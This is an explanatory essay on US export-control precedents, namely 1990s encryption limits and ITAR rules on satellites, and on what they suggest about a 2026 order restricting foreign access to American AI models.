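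These limits affected Americans too, although they could legally use any encryption within the United States. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption in the United States and Canada, but weakened the online version because foreigners could download it. Many more Americans used the online version because it was more convenient. As in June 2026, a company that couldn't separate foreigners from Americans restricted both, but Netscape could still offer them a browser.

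When the US restricted encryption exports, many companies made only one version of their products, weak enough to export. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that writing a second version was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting it was not. A developer that offered foreigners a weaker model would have similar costs, and would also have to tell them that Americans were getting a better one.

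Industry groups predicted large losses. The council collected the first three of these estimates, and a Stanford University web page gives the fourth.

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6 billion to $9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Revenue at risk in 2000 from encryption products | $3 billion to $6 billion, plus $30 billion to $60 billion from related computer systems |
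| Economic Strategy Institute | Total losses from 1998 to 2002, including indirect effects | $35 billion to $95 billion |

The council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign bank might never ask an American company for a quote, and nobody would know whether export rules or high prices had put it off. If the bank rejected a spreadsheet program because of its weak encryption, it was also unclear whether to count the loss as the whole program or only the encryption. Anthropic has the same problem, because it can count cancelled accounts but not the hospitals that decided never to open one. The government dropped most of the controls partway through the Economic Strategy Institute's forecast period, so the forecast could not be fairly tested.

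The National Research Council found that export controls on encryption slowed its spread abroad. Anyone could download free encryption programs, but they were inconvenient and had little support. Few foreign companies built encryption into popular software. Open-weight models are much better substitutes today because established cloud companies run and support them. Long-lasting controls on American models would therefore probably lose their effect sooner.

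Three people argued in court that the encryption rules violated their freedom of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the programmer Phil Karn received permission to export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. A federal court in Washington rejected his challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, won before three appeals judges in 1999, but the court withdrew their opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In April 2000, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

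The government had already loosened the rules by then, and the Supreme Court never decided the question. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit may end much the same way, since Commerce withdrew the June order before a ruling. The encryption cases would also be of limited help to an AI developer trying to export weights, because nobody reads a model's weights the way programmers read source code to learn from one another.

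The government relaxed the key limits in stages. From late 1996 companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way to recover the keys, a condition the government dropped in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. Foreigners working for American companies in the United States no longer needed a licence to work on encryption, according to *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS).

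Diffie and Landau attribute the change to demand from the internet, the spread of open-source software and the military's wish to buy ordinary commercial products. Congress was also pressing for it, and a clear majority of the House, 258 members, co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Both writers worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports, but their explanation fits the order of events.

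### Satellite controls after 1999

In March 1999 commercial satellites came under the State Department's strict rules for weapons exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had ordered the change after allegations that two American manufacturers had helped China find out why its rockets were failing, help that might also have improved its missiles.

American satellite manufacturers' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to a 2007 government study (discussed in Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*). The Space Review gives a fall from 83% to 50%, so the figures depend on what is counted. It also reported that Chinese operators had stopped buying satellites covered by the American rules. Companies reported in the 2007 study that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006,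 about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue.

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts covered by the rules. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* described European companies gradually designing American components out of their satellites and rocket motors. In a later government survey, 223 companies, about a fifth of those that answered, said the controls had encouraged foreign competitors to offer ITAR-free products.

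William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, described the market share as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). But Hoffner found that the American share was already returning to its old level by 2009. It reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. Satellites returned to Commerce Department rules in 2014, but the ban on selling them to China remained.

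The controls also took effect at a bad time for the industry. Telecommunications companies cut back after the dot-com crash, and several American satellite operators went bankrupt. Worldwide revenue from making satellites had already fallen from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. Via Satellite (2000) accepted that it might be impossible to say how much of the American decline the controls had caused.

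Hoffner adds that the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, often at least three years after the customer orders it. Much of the high American share in the late 1990s therefore came from orders placed under an earlier period of ITAR control. The same delay supports the view that the tighter rules hurt American sales, because customers would have ordered many of the satellites launched in 2002–2005 soon after the rules changed. The later recovery is better evidence against permanent damage, though the American share might have been higher without the controls.

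By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had given up its ITAR-free satellites. State Department investigators found that the most profitable of them had always contained controlled American parts for which suppliers had failed to get licences. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes "sovereign AI" as a growing goal after the June order. Its buyers could face a similar problem if their models run on Nvidia's chips.

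### What the precedents predict for AI models

Nvidia's experience supports the prediction that a developer with more demand than it can serve will keep growing under a narrow export control. It applies much better to a ban on sales to China than to the June order, and it holds only while computing power is scarce.

The encryption controls are a better guide to a rule that covers nearly all foreigners. They suggest that Americans would get a worse service too, that nobody would be able to measure the lost sales, and that the government would eventually drop the rule if customers could get a good free alternative. But getting from the 40-bit agreement to the rules of January 2000 took almost eight years, far longer than any model stays at the frontier.

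The satellite case suggests that the customers a control targets will leave, and that foreign competitors will advertise their independence from Washington. The think tank CEPA cites satellites and encryption to argue that export controls create foreign competitors without weakening America's opponents. This overstates both cases, because American satellite makers regained their market share and the encryption controls did delay foreign users.

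The precedents differ most on whether lost customers come back. American satellite makers recovered, and Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips again when both governments let them. But three years after losing Chinese customers to trade restrictions, the suppliers in the New York Fed study had not replaced them. AI customers can leave and return more easily than any of these buyers. A bank in Frankfurt could move its work from Claude to another model and back within a few months, so its choice would depend more on whether it expected another export-control order than on the cost of switching.
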